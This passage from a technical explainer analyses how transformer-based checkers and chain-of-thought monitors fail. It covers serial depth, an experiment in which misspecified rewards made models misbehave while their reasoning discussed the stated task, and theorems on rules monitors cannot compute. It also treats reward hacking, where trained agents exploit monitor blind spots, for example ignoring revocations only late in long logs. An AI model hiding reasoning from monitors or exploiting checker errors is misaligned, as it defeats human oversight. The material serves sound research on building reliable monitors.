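With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 symbols, this gives a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. Running the layers twice before each written symbol would double the depth, and 1,000 steps of reasoning in hidden vectors would raise it to almost five million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000. Developers can calculate the depth before training and use it when choosing a design.

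The measure has known flaws. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of a long chain of very small computations, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this result as a fault in their definition. It also ignores what later training does to the text, so the depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning makes a model's chain of thought unreadable. They chose to ignore later training because nobody could otherwise calculate the depth in advance.

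Overseers therefore still have to test how readable the text is. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. They say the cause is unclear but greater depth may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

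### Necessary text that misleads its reader

The theorems concern how many symbols a transformer writes, not what the symbols mean. A transformer could follow the master key just as well by writing five harmless phrases, one for each holder, and an overseer who didn't know the code would learn nothing from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle hide computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text. They also cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought for a task struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor.

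Misbehaviour may also need no written reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when training rewards something other than what the prompt requests. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same prompts, giving one model a reward that matched the task and the other a misspecified reward.

| Task in the prompt | What the misspecified reward favoured |
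|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two answers that people had rated equally good | Giving the answer from a Gemini model 0.9 and the one from a Claude model 0.1 |
| Write a program that solves a problem | Passing at least one of the tests but failing at least one |

Another language model, the monitor, then read the stated task, the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the final answer. It had to judge whether the monitored model was pursuing the stated task or a different one. Yan and Hewitt ran this experiment on three base models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each.

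Models trained on the misspecified reward produced the behaviour it rewarded in 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 5 per cent for the other models. The stronger of two monitors flagged only 18 per cent of these violations. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long even though the chain of thought was mostly about staying within the limit.

Yan and Hewitt report two scores for the monitor, on which 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.13 for recognizing violations that the misspecified reward caused and 0.17 for recognizing which reward a model was trained on. On the second score, a monitor that flipped a coin would get 0.25 and one that never raised an alarm would get 0, so the low average mainly reflects missed violations. Scores for the judging task were at most 0.04, and those for programming varied widely between seeds.

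These results are compatible with the argument from serial depth. Writing too much or preferring one company's model takes little serial computation, so a model can do either without writing down why. The experiments show that a model can discuss the stated task at length in its chain of thought when training has taught it to do something else, but not whether it could hide misbehaviour that requires long planning.

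Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy that works without knowing what is wrong with the reward. A language model reads training samples that earned different rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn reward, and add it to the prompts during training. The models then wrote openly about the misspecified reward, for example "We need to produce buggy solution". The two scores rose by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. The method needs the training samples and a new training run, so a company that buys a finished model cannot apply it.

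## Whether the limits appear at realistic lengths and in trained networks

Every deployed checker has a maximum trace length, so it can receive only finitely many different traces. A large enough network can give the right verdict on all of them, whatever the rule, for example by storing a table of answers. A company whose logs never exceed 10,000 events might therefore conclude that it can ignore theorems about inputs of every length.

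The weak point is "large enough", because six types of event give about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ traces of length 100, far more than any network could store. A realistic network needs a method instead of storing them all. It is important how fast the resources for that method grow with the length of the trace, and this depends heavily on the rule.

### What longer traces cost

A deep network can check the key-swap rule in only about log₂ n rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can check any finite-automaton rule by running the same block of layers about log₂ n times. Because the weights are the same for every round and trace length, each position has to use its own number to find the information it needs in each round. This requires division with remainder, which seven layers can do. An earlier construction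 by Liu and colleagues needed different weights for every length.

An ordinary transformer with enough layers can do the same up to a fixed length:

| Layers | Longest trace for any finite-automaton rule | Largest graph for deciding connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 events | 128 nodes |
| 80 | about 440,000 events | about 2.1 billion nodes |

The 48 extra layers multiply the usable trace length by about 4,000, so each doubling takes four more layers. If width were increased instead of depth, it would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on hard regular languages and found that the depth needed for successful training grew with log n, close to the theoretical requirement.

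For the key-swap rule, the objection is largely right in theory, because an 80-layer monitor could follow more swaps than most logs contain. But the figures come from hand-built weights that use the network's full depth for a single rule.

The even-toggle rule also has a finite automaton, so the same figures apply, but the rule is harder for a shallow network that works by counting. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a capped version, in which the number of toggles must be even and at most 2k. A formula can list the permitted numbers of toggles, which are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k. The paper proves that in two restricted forms of C-RASP, one of which matches fixed-precision transformers, no formula is much shorter than this list. On a trace that contains only toggles, the quantity in each comparison moves in one direction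 as the trace gets longer, so the comparison holds over a single unbroken range of lengths. The permitted numbers have gaps between them, so the formula needs roughly one comparison for each. The rule "more than k toggles" needs only one comparison, however large k is.

Transformers that round every number cannot check the budget rule at all lengths, but limiting the trace length helps. Zetzsche and colleagues show that any C-RASP program has an equivalent for traces of at most n events that compares counts only with fixed numbers. The equivalent's size is polynomial in n and in the size of the original program. A count up to n has about log₂ n binary digits, so a small logical circuit can compare two such counts.

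Some rules require a very large program in the logic but only a small network. Suppose a log lists L = 2^m accounts, each marked "frozen" or "active", and a checker must report the status of one account named at the end. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) proves that one softmax head can do this with vectors of only m + 2 numbers, because the named account matches its own entry better than any other. A C-RASP program stores the list only as counts. With s counts, each between 0 and L, it can distinguish at most (L + 1)^s of the 2^L possible lists, so it needs at least L / log₂(L + 1) counts. For about a million accounts (m = 20), the head can use vectors of 22 numbers, while the program needs more than 52,000 counts.

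The exact match between C-RASP and softmax transformers that round the result of attention therefore concerns only which rules they can express. A small transformer may correspond to an enormous C-RASP program, so a rule that no reasonably sized program can express is not necessarily hard for a transformer.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues also compared the predictions of seven theories with what trained networks do. Four are the star-free languages, AC⁰, TC⁰ and C-RASP. Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats positions as machines with unlimited computing power that can exchange only a limited amount of data in each round. The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) splits a trace in two and limits how much information about the first part can reach the second. The seventh, sensitivity, concerns what networks can learn.

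Altabaa and colleagues worked out whether each of 19 tasks should be easy or hard under each theory, and proved new results where the literature had none. For a theory such as TC⁰, which gives only an upper bound, "easy" means that the theory does not rule the task out.

They ran three kinds of experiment, in which n is the size of the input:

- **Same size.** They trained four-layer transformers on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on fresh inputs of that size. Training sets had up to 65,536 examples, and each set-up had five random seeds.
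- **Longer inputs.** They trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They tried 27 configurations, combining three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, again with five seeds each.
- **Language models.** They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off and inputs of size up to 128.

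To make tasks comparable, they rescaled most accuracies to (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. A task counted as solved if the best run or model reached 90 per cent at the largest size. In the test on longer inputs, a single run had to reach 90 per cent at every size.

| Task | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? | Solved | Solved | Solved |
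| Majority | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Parity | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Look up the symbol at a given position | Solved | Not compared | Failed |
| Look up two bits and take their AND or parity | Failed | Not compared | Failed |
| AND or parity of two fixed, hidden positions | Solved | Solved | Not tested |
| Binary addition | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Brackets of one type, nested at most four deep | Solved | Failed | Failed |
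| Brackets of one type, any depth | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| Brackets of two types, nested at most four deep | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| Brackets of two types, any depth | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| One-hop retrieval | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Two-hop or three-hop retrieval | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Does the graph contain a given edge? | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Does a path connect two nodes (directed or undirected)? | Failed | Failed | Failed |

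The next table shows how many predictions were correct. Sensitivity applies to only some tasks. The last row shows the score for predicting that every task is hard.

| Theory | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
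| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Everything is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that cover all the tasks, but for language models none of them beat blanket pessimism.

Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. In the same-size experiment, 34 of the theories' 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of their 83 "easy" ones. Part of the difference arises because most tasks turned out to be hard. The rest may be because "easy" predictions usually rely on hand-built weights that training may not find, or on an upper bound that is too loose.

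### Where the predictions failed

The theories based on hard attention failed most clearly on majority. A head that reads one position, or a fixed number of them, cannot compare two counts that grow without limit, so majority is hard under the star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO theories. Small transformers learned it anyway, and stayed accurate on inputs eight times longer than any in training.

No C-RASP program can perform one-hop retrieval, which returns the event that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current event. If a log ends in a payment, for example, the task is to find the previous payment and return the event right after it. A C-RASP program for this task could be turned into one that detects two grants with no revocation between them, however many log-ins intervene, and no C-RASP program can do that. Yet transformers learned one-hop retrieval, and in 5 of the 27 configurations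 they still solved it at size 256. They solved two-hop retrieval only for inputs of size 8 in the same-size experiment, and they never solved three-hop retrieval.

One-hop retrieval resembles the last-setting rule, since both require finding a recent event of a particular kind. The test inputs were random sequences drawn from four symbols, with no immediate repeats, so the occurrence the network had to find was only four positions back on average. It was more than 20 positions back in fewer than one case in 2,000. The test therefore shows that a long history does not interfere with finding a recent event, but it does not show whether a network can find a permission that an administrator granted 5,000 events ago.

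The five networks trained on parity did not learn even their own training examples, getting only 49.7 to 59.1 per cent of a sample of them right. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a table with 256 entries would have been enough, and the largest training set, with 65,536 examples, covered them many times over. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was training, although several theories had predicted failure on the ground that transformers cannot express parity. The runs lasted only 2,048 steps, so more training might have helped.

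Small transformers did not learn to tell whether a graph contains a given edge when only the final answer was labelled, which matters to anyone who trains a reward model on one score per trace. When Altabaa and colleagues moved the question to the front and labelled every edge in the list as a match or not, the networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best network reached 87 per cent.

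The bracket tasks resemble the budget rule, with approvals as opening brackets and payments as closing ones. At unlimited depth, the network used in the same-size experiment handled up to 64 pairs. On longer inputs, one run out of 135 succeeded up to 256 pairs. The network in that run had no position vectors, and its inputs began with a start marker, as in Yang and Chiang's hand-built counting network. Other tasks needed other designs, such as relative position encodings for one-hop retrieval, and no single encoding worked for every task.

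Without reasoning, none of the five language models could reliably find the majority among 128 bits, which a four-layer network can learn to do. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to the largest size, the exceptions being the bracket tasks, binary addition and one of the look-up tasks. Its success at path-finding agrees with the results on chain of thought, since written steps let a transformer solve that problem, which is probably beyond a single pass. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026, so current ones may do better.

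### Traces longer than any in training

A checker usually has to process some logs that are longer than its training examples. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves under what conditions an idealized learner would handle them. For each n, this learner picks a transformer whose complexity is close to the minimum among those that are right on every input up to length n/2. The complexity measure includes the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention to distant positions.

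The theorem covers functions that one idealized transformer can compute at every length, using only positional information that repeats periodically or concerns nearby events. For these functions, once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. The complexity of the chosen transformers stays bounded, so they can implement only finitely many algorithms. Any wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and as n grows, that input eventually falls within the training range and rules the algorithm out.

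Every C-RASP program computes a function of this kind, so the guarantee covers the order rule and the budget rule. C-RASP programs cannot compute parity, even with periodic and local information about position. In experiments, Huang and colleagues found that the theory predicted successes and failures on a range of algorithmic tasks and formal languages.

The guarantee does not specify the length at which it takes effect, and real training does not cover every short input or minimize this measure of complexity. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, with a guarantee for learning when the vocabulary grows, as in a log where new account names keep appearing. That guarantee assumes the same kind of idealized learner.

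Li and Cotterell tested the narrower past-only fragment in the same way. Their trained transformers scored 100 per cent on longer strings for every language inside the fragment. They made errors on every language outside it, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

The past-only fragment and C-RASP give different predictions for some tasks, and which one better matches the experiments depends on the task. Networks learned majority, which is in C-RASP but outside the fragment. The fragment excludes majority because of rounding, which hardly matters for a few hundred events. Brackets with limited nesting are also in C-RASP but outside the fragment, because an automaton that tracks the depth has to return to earlier states. No configuration solved these tasks up to the largest size, so the fragment gave the better prediction for them.

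Yang and colleagues' experiments on depth had similarly mixed results, which matched the theory closely for short procedures but less closely for long ones.

Zetzsche and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on the capped even-toggle rule, using strings of up to 50 symbols (256 for k = 64), and tested them on strings two to three times as long.

| k | Even and at most 2k | More than k |
|---|---|---|
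| 4 | 93.1% | at least 93.8% |
| 8 | 84.2% | at least 93.8% |
| 16 | 82.5% | at least 93.8% |
| 32 | 85.6% | 93.8% |
| 64 | 74.2% | 98.4% |

The middle column is weaker than it looks, because a checker that tested only the cap and ignored whether the number was even would score at least 75 per cent. Half of the test strings met the rule, and a quarter broke it by exceeding the cap with an even number. At k = 64, the trained network did slightly worse than that checker would. Capping the number of toggles makes the rule expressible in C-RASP, but the networks still did not learn it reliably at moderate values of k.

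### Why training misses some rules

Parity is a case where suitable weights exist and training does not find them. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this by how strongly a rule depends on individual events. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function f on n bits is

the average, over all inputs x, of the number of bits whose flip changes f(x).

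For parity this is n, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it grows only with the square root of n, and is about 8 for 100 bits, because a single flip changes the answer only when the vote is nearly tied.

Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must also be highly sensitive to its own weights. Intuitively, when attention averages over n events, changing one of them moves the average by about 1/n. Later parts of the network have to magnify this difference to reverse the output, and they also magnify small errors in the weights. Good settings of the weights therefore lie in a very small region surrounded by much worse ones. Training moves the weights in small steps and is unlikely to find such a region. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the area around the solution became steeper for parity as inputs got longer, but did not change significantly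 for majority.

Later work is consistent with this. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a 2025 finding by Vasudeva and colleagues that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and flatter minima in the loss landscape.

The theory formally covers only functions of random bits, but the key-swap rule behaves similarly. In a long random log, two out of five swaps involve the current holder of the master key. Deleting one of these swaps means the key ends with a different person, which changes the verdict in two out of five cases. So about 16% of swaps would each change the verdict if deleted, however long the log is.

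Low sensitivity does not guarantee success, since small transformers failed at binary addition and at the parity of two looked-up bits, which both have low sensitivity. Results showing that a rule is easy to learn are still at an early stage. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* bounds the number of examples needed to learn a rule that has a small C-RASP program. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the network's depth times its width. It applies to a learner that draws random weights until they fit all the training data, which would take far too long in practice. It also guarantees accuracy only on traces like those in training.

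### From a theorem to a trained checker

The table pairs each example rule with the closest experiment.

| Rule | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Past-only languages (Li and Cotterell) | Right on all longer strings |
| Last-setting | One-hop retrieval (Altabaa and colleagues) | Learned in some configurations, with short look-backs |
| Budget | Brackets of one type, any depth (Altabaa and colleagues) | One run in 135 worked on inputs up to eight times longer |
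| Even-toggle | Parity (Altabaa and colleagues) | Not learned, even on training data |
| Key-swap | Hard regular languages (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Learned if depth grew with log n |
| Leak-path | Directed paths (Altabaa and colleagues) | Not learned, even with eight nodes |

If a theorem shows that a class of networks cannot compute a rule, developers have good reason to expect a trained network of that class to fail, but the theorem rarely establishes at what length. Failures on parity already appeared at eight bits, where no theorem rules out success. Rounding makes the budget rule impossible for fixed-precision transformers, but it may not matter until a log has many millions of events. The depth figures give a rough idea of a particular model's usable length, which only measurement can confirm.

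A theorem that a network can check a rule is weaker evidence about a trained checker, but it helps developers diagnose failures. If suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them, developers can try labeling individual events, adding data or encoding position differently. The edge task became learnable after such a change. If no suitable weights exist, these measures can at best extend the range of lengths on which the checker happens to work.

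In either case, the tests should include traces on which a shortcut would fail. For the last-setting rule, these are traces with thousands of irrelevant events between a revocation and the next restricted action. For the budget rule, they are long traces in which payments stay level with approvals except at one point somewhere in the middle, where they exceed approvals by one.

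## What follows when a rule lies beyond the checker

The table summarizes the results for the six rules. "Yes" means some network of that design provably checks the rule at every size, and "No" means provably none does. The two remaining entries depend on an open question. The transformers in the first three rows have no position vectors. Graph networks take graphs as input, so the five rules about traces do not apply to them.

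| Design | Order | Last-setting | Budget | Even-toggle | Key-swap | Leak-path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, rightmost ties | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Softmax, every number rounded | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Softmax, exact sums inside attention | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single pass with padding, precision proportional to log n | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Impossible if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Impossible if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
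| Diagonal state-space model, floating point, no negative multipliers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Recurrent network, fixed precision | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chain of thought, polynomially many symbols | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graph network, fixed depth | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| Recurrent graph network with halting signal | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

In the last column, a network that reads traces receives the permission graph as a list of arrows, with node names spelled out in a fixed alphabet. All the "No" entries for such networks have the same short proof. Suppose the list begins with an arrow from the secret store to a node with an m-bit name. When m is large, a finite automaton has too few states to distinguish all 2^m possible names. A C-RASP program with s counts can't distinguish them either, because after n symbols its counts can take at most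 (n + 1)^s combinations of values, which grows more slowly than 2^m. So some two names, a and b, leave the checker in the same state. If the list then ends with an arrow from a to the public channel, there is a leak if the first arrow went to a but not if it went to b, and the checker gives the same verdict for both.

If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, it also differs from NL, which contains NC¹, so one condition covers both open entries. Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. After OpenAI proved new lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". Eight days later, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself fill in the two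 entries, because TC⁰ and NC¹ both lie inside P.

### Two inputs with one verdict

The proof about node names follows a general pattern. If one input meets a rule and another breaks it, but a checker gives both the same verdict, the checker is wrong about one of them.

Sometimes no network in a whole class can tell a particular pair of inputs apart. For example, message-passing networks can't distinguish two triangles from a ring of six. More often the pair depends on the size of the network, as with the rings for the leak-path rule. Developers can enlarge a checker until it handles a known pair, but the larger checker will fail on another pair. Setting a maximum log length may exclude that other pair, if the network is large enough for the rule in question.

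This argument does not show which of the two inputs the checker gets wrong, so the error may be a missed violation or a false alarm.

### Fifteen toggles and sixteen

For first-order formulas, one can find such pairs with Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé games. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play on two traces for r rounds. In each round, Spoiler picks a position in either trace and Duplicator replies with a position in the other. Duplicator wins if the chosen positions have the same events in the same order in both traces.

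The number of rounds corresponds to quantifier depth, the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. For example, "some event has an event before it and an event after it" has three quantifiers but depth two. Duplicator can always win the r-round game exactly when the two traces satisfy the same formulas of depth at most r.

If both traces consist only of toggles and have different lengths, Duplicator can win r rounds exactly when the shorter trace has at least 2^r − 1 toggles. *Multi-Structural Games and Number of Quantifiers* (Fagin, Lenchner and colleagues, 2021) gives a full proof. For r = 4 the bound is 15. The next table follows a game on traces of 16 and 15 toggles in which Spoiler always aims for the middle of the longer stretch.

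| Round | Unequal stretches before the round | Toggle both players pick | Unequal stretches after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 and 15 | 8th | 8 and 7 |
| 2 | 8 and 7 | 4th | 4 and 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 3 | 2nd | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 1st | 1 and 0 |

In a fifth round, Spoiler could pick the one remaining toggle, and Duplicator would have no reply. Each pick divides a stretch in two, and Duplicator is safe if the matching parts are equally long or both long enough for the remaining rounds. Each extra round therefore doubles the safe length and adds one for the picked toggle.

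Sixteen toggles meet the even-toggle rule and fifteen break it, but every formula of depth four gives the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. The same holds when the toggles form an unbroken run inside a longer log, because Duplicator can copy Spoiler's picks outside the run. Deeper formulas fail in the same way on longer runs. *Two first-order logics of permutations* (2018) compares 2^r events with 2^r − 1, where r is the formula's depth, to show that no first-order formula of any depth can express "an even number".

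Quantifier depth differs from the number of layers, and a hard-attention transformer without position vectors fails with far fewer toggles than these figures suggest. All toggles start with the same vector. In the first layer, the first toggle has nothing earlier to attend to, while all the others attend to the same vector, so only the first can differ from the rest. After two layers, only the first two can differ, and so on. In the last of L layers, the end marker can therefore attend to the same kinds of vector after L toggles as after L + 1. A four-layer network of this kind must give the same output for four toggles as for five.

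### From a rare error to a rewarded one

Logs with 15 toggles may almost never occur, and a checker that fails only on them could be right about nearly every ordinary log. But training an agent against the checker changes which logs occur, because any behaviour that raises the score becomes more common, including behaviour the checker wrongly approves.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies π and π′ with

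J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy score and makes the true result worse.

This definition requires the proxy to rank the worse policy strictly higher, so giving two traces the same verdict is not enough. Suppose a checker passes every log with 15 or more toggles and judges all shorter logs correctly, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. A policy that always toggles 15 times and one that always toggles 16 times then earn the same proxy score.

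A policy that sometimes fails turns the tie into a reversal:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always toggle 15 times | 1 | 0 |
| Toggle 16 times in half of the logs and once in the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for finite environments where the reward depends on the current state and action. If an agent may use any randomized policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

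With finitely many policies, some omissions from a proxy are harmless. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot never randomizes. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth more.

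A small incentive is enough to break the tie. Suppose the switch controls logging, which starts on, and both rewards include a bonus of 0.01 if logging ends up off, since the job then runs faster. Fifteen toggles now give a proxy reward of 1.01 and a true reward of 0.01, while sixteen give 1 for both. The same bonus applies on shorter logs, but there the checker's penalty outweighs it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to how developers choose proxies. It starts from a base policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

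The logging example meets this definition too. Suppose that, before training, 10 per cent of logs leave the switch off after fewer than 15 toggles and 0.1 per cent leave it off after 15 or more. If we treat each log as a single decision, the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.99, and the base policy earns an average true reward of about 0.90. The policy that maximizes the proxy leaves logging off after at least 15 toggles in every log, up from one in a thousand, and earns an average true reward of 0.01.

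Only some steps on the way from a theorem about networks to actual harm are themselves theorems.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Every checker in the class gives some compliant trace and some violation the same verdict | Theorem about idealized networks |
| The checker is wrong about one of the two | Follows directly |
| It misses the violation instead of raising a false alarm | Depends on the checker, so developers have to test it |
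| The proxy is hackable | Theorem for finite environments, if the agent can randomize and neither reward is constant |
| Training finds a policy that exploits the error | Inference |
| The exploit does real harm | Inference |

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues hand-built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. Those proxies were wrong by design, not because a network was too weak to compute the right reward, so the experiments support the inference only by analogy.

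### Four kinds of mismatch

A checker may be too weak for its rule, as a hard-attention monitor is for the budget rule. The company must then either use a different design, such as a transformer that keeps exact sums inside attention, or have an ordinary program keep the count alongside the network.

The acting system may also be too weak to follow the rule. Suppose an agent reads a long log of key swaps and must make one last swap that returns the master key to its first holder. To do this, it needs to know who has the key now. If it must answer in a single pass, it cannot always get this right unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. A perfect reward function would not remove this limit, and heavy penalties could teach the agent to avoid handling keys. Letting the agent write down the holder after each swap would solve the problem.

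The problem is more worrying when the agent can compute distinctions that its checker cannot. For example, a recurrent agent under the last-setting rule can record in its hidden state whether it currently has permission, but a softmax monitor that rounds every number loses this information after enough grants and revocations. If the monitor then lets actions through, training could produce an agent that respects revocations early in a log and ignores them later, without the monitor flagging any violations. An agent that also could not track permissions would sometimes break the rule, but it could not limit its violations to the cases where they benefit it.

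Finally, a checker may be strong enough but receive wrong basic statements. Every trace-reading design in the table can check the order rule. But if an agent pays a supplier in gift cards and the labelling function records this as "office supplies", the trace contains no payment, and the checker correctly finds that the trace meets the rule.

How much damage a wrong label does depends on the rule. If the labelling function misses a revocation, the last-setting checker is wrong only until the next setting. If it misses a payment, the budget checker allows one payment too many from then on. The even-toggle rule is especially fragile. If the labelling function misses each of n toggles independently with probability p, the final verdict is right with probability

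(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

With 100 toggles and a one per cent error rate, this is 57 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin.

These mismatches can look the same to the company, which sees only that violations go unpunished or that the agent keeps failing. Simple tests help to tell them apart. If a checker fails on raw logs but works on hand-labelled ones, the problem is in the labelling. If an agent starts to comply once its prompt states who holds the key, it probably could not keep track of that on its own.

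### Stricter rules that a weaker checker can enforce

A checker that cannot express a rule may still be able to enforce a stricter one. If every trace that meets the stricter rule also meets the original, the checker never misses a violation of the original. However, it raises a false alarm for every trace that meets the original rule but not the stricter one.

| Original rule | Checker | Stricter rule | Compliant traces it flags |
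|---|---|---|---|
| Even-toggle | First-order formula of depth four | The number of toggles is even and at most 14 | Those with 16 or more toggles |
| Last-setting | Softmax, every number rounded | Before each restricted action there is a grant and no revocation | Those with an action under a permission that was revoked and then granted again |
| Budget | Hard attention | There is an approval before the first payment and between any two payments | Those with two approvals in a row and then two payments in a row |
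| Key-swap | Any trace-reading design in the table | The first holder of the master key takes part in no swap | Those in which the master key leaves and comes back |
| Leak-path | Graph network with one layer and a readout | No arrow leaves a secret store | Those in which a store has only harmless links |

For logs that contain only toggles, the first substitute is the best possible formula of depth four. Every formula of that depth gives the same result for all runs of 15 or more toggles, so one that catches every violation must reject all of these runs, including the compliant ones. The false alarm rate depends on how people use the switch. If toggles occur at random and average six per log, the formula flags about one compliant log in 1,300. At an average of 12, it flags nearly one in five, or about 1,900 false alarms a day if there are 10,000 compliant logs. With one more level of quantifiers,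 a formula can accept compliant logs with up to 30 toggles, and at an average of 12 it flags only about two compliant logs in a million.

For the key-swap rule, the substitute is nearly useless. In a log of ten random swaps, the master key ends up where it started about 20 per cent of the time, but the first holder stays out of every swap only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰). The checker would therefore flag about 97 per cent of compliant logs.

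The budget substitute may have little drawback, because the company can adopt it as policy. If staff issue each approval only when a payment is due, the traces that would cause false alarms no longer occur.

In training, a stricter rule changes what the agent does. An agent rewarded for passing the even-toggle substitute would learn to stay below 15 toggles, so it would lose flexibility instead of setting off alarms. A policy that always earns the full proxy reward never breaks the original rule. The proxy is still hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, because always toggling 16 times earns the full true reward but nothing from the proxy. They consider errors in this direction much less worrying, since an agent is unlikely to discover complex behaviour that the proxy does not reward. They make an exception for simple behaviour. If an agent shows such behaviour early in training,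 the true reward may at first rise along with the proxy and then fall as the agent abandons the behaviour.

A guarantee about the log can sometimes remove the need for a stricter rule. Suppose the logging program records a permission setting only when it changes, so that grants and revocations alternate, starting with a grant. The latest setting is then "granted" exactly when grants outnumber revocations, so a transformer that can count but cannot find the latest setting can check the last-setting rule without false alarms. The check fails if an agent can get a second, redundant grant into the log, because grants will still outnumber revocations after the next revocation.

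Annotations can help even if nobody trusts their author. For the key-swap rule, someone could write down who holds the master key after each swap. The checker would then only have to compare each note with the swap and the previous note, and it would detect the first false one. LTL can express this comparison.

A similar method works for the leak-path rule. Someone marks every node that secret data might reach, and a graph network with one layer and a readout checks that every secret store is marked, no public channel is marked, and no arrow leads from a marked node to an unmarked one. A graph that passes has no leak, because any path from a secret store to a public channel would have to include an arrow from a marked node to an unmarked one. If the marks are right, every graph without a leak passes. Wrong marks can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a leak, as long as the graph contains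 every arrow and the stores and channels are labeled correctly.

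## Reward functions that can be written, represented and learned

Training an agent to follow a rule can fail in three ways. The language in which developers write reward functions may be unable to express the rule. The network they train as a reward model may be unable to compute it. And an agent that receives exactly the right reward may never learn to track what the rule depends on, such as who holds the master key. The theorems about classes of networks mainly concern the reward model, so a company that has chosen a suitable architecture for it still has to check the reward language and what the agent learns.

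### Rewards that depend on a single step

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Most algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each step's reward count a little less than the previous step's. According to the "reward hypothesis", maximizing a total of single-step rewards can capture everything people mean by goals.

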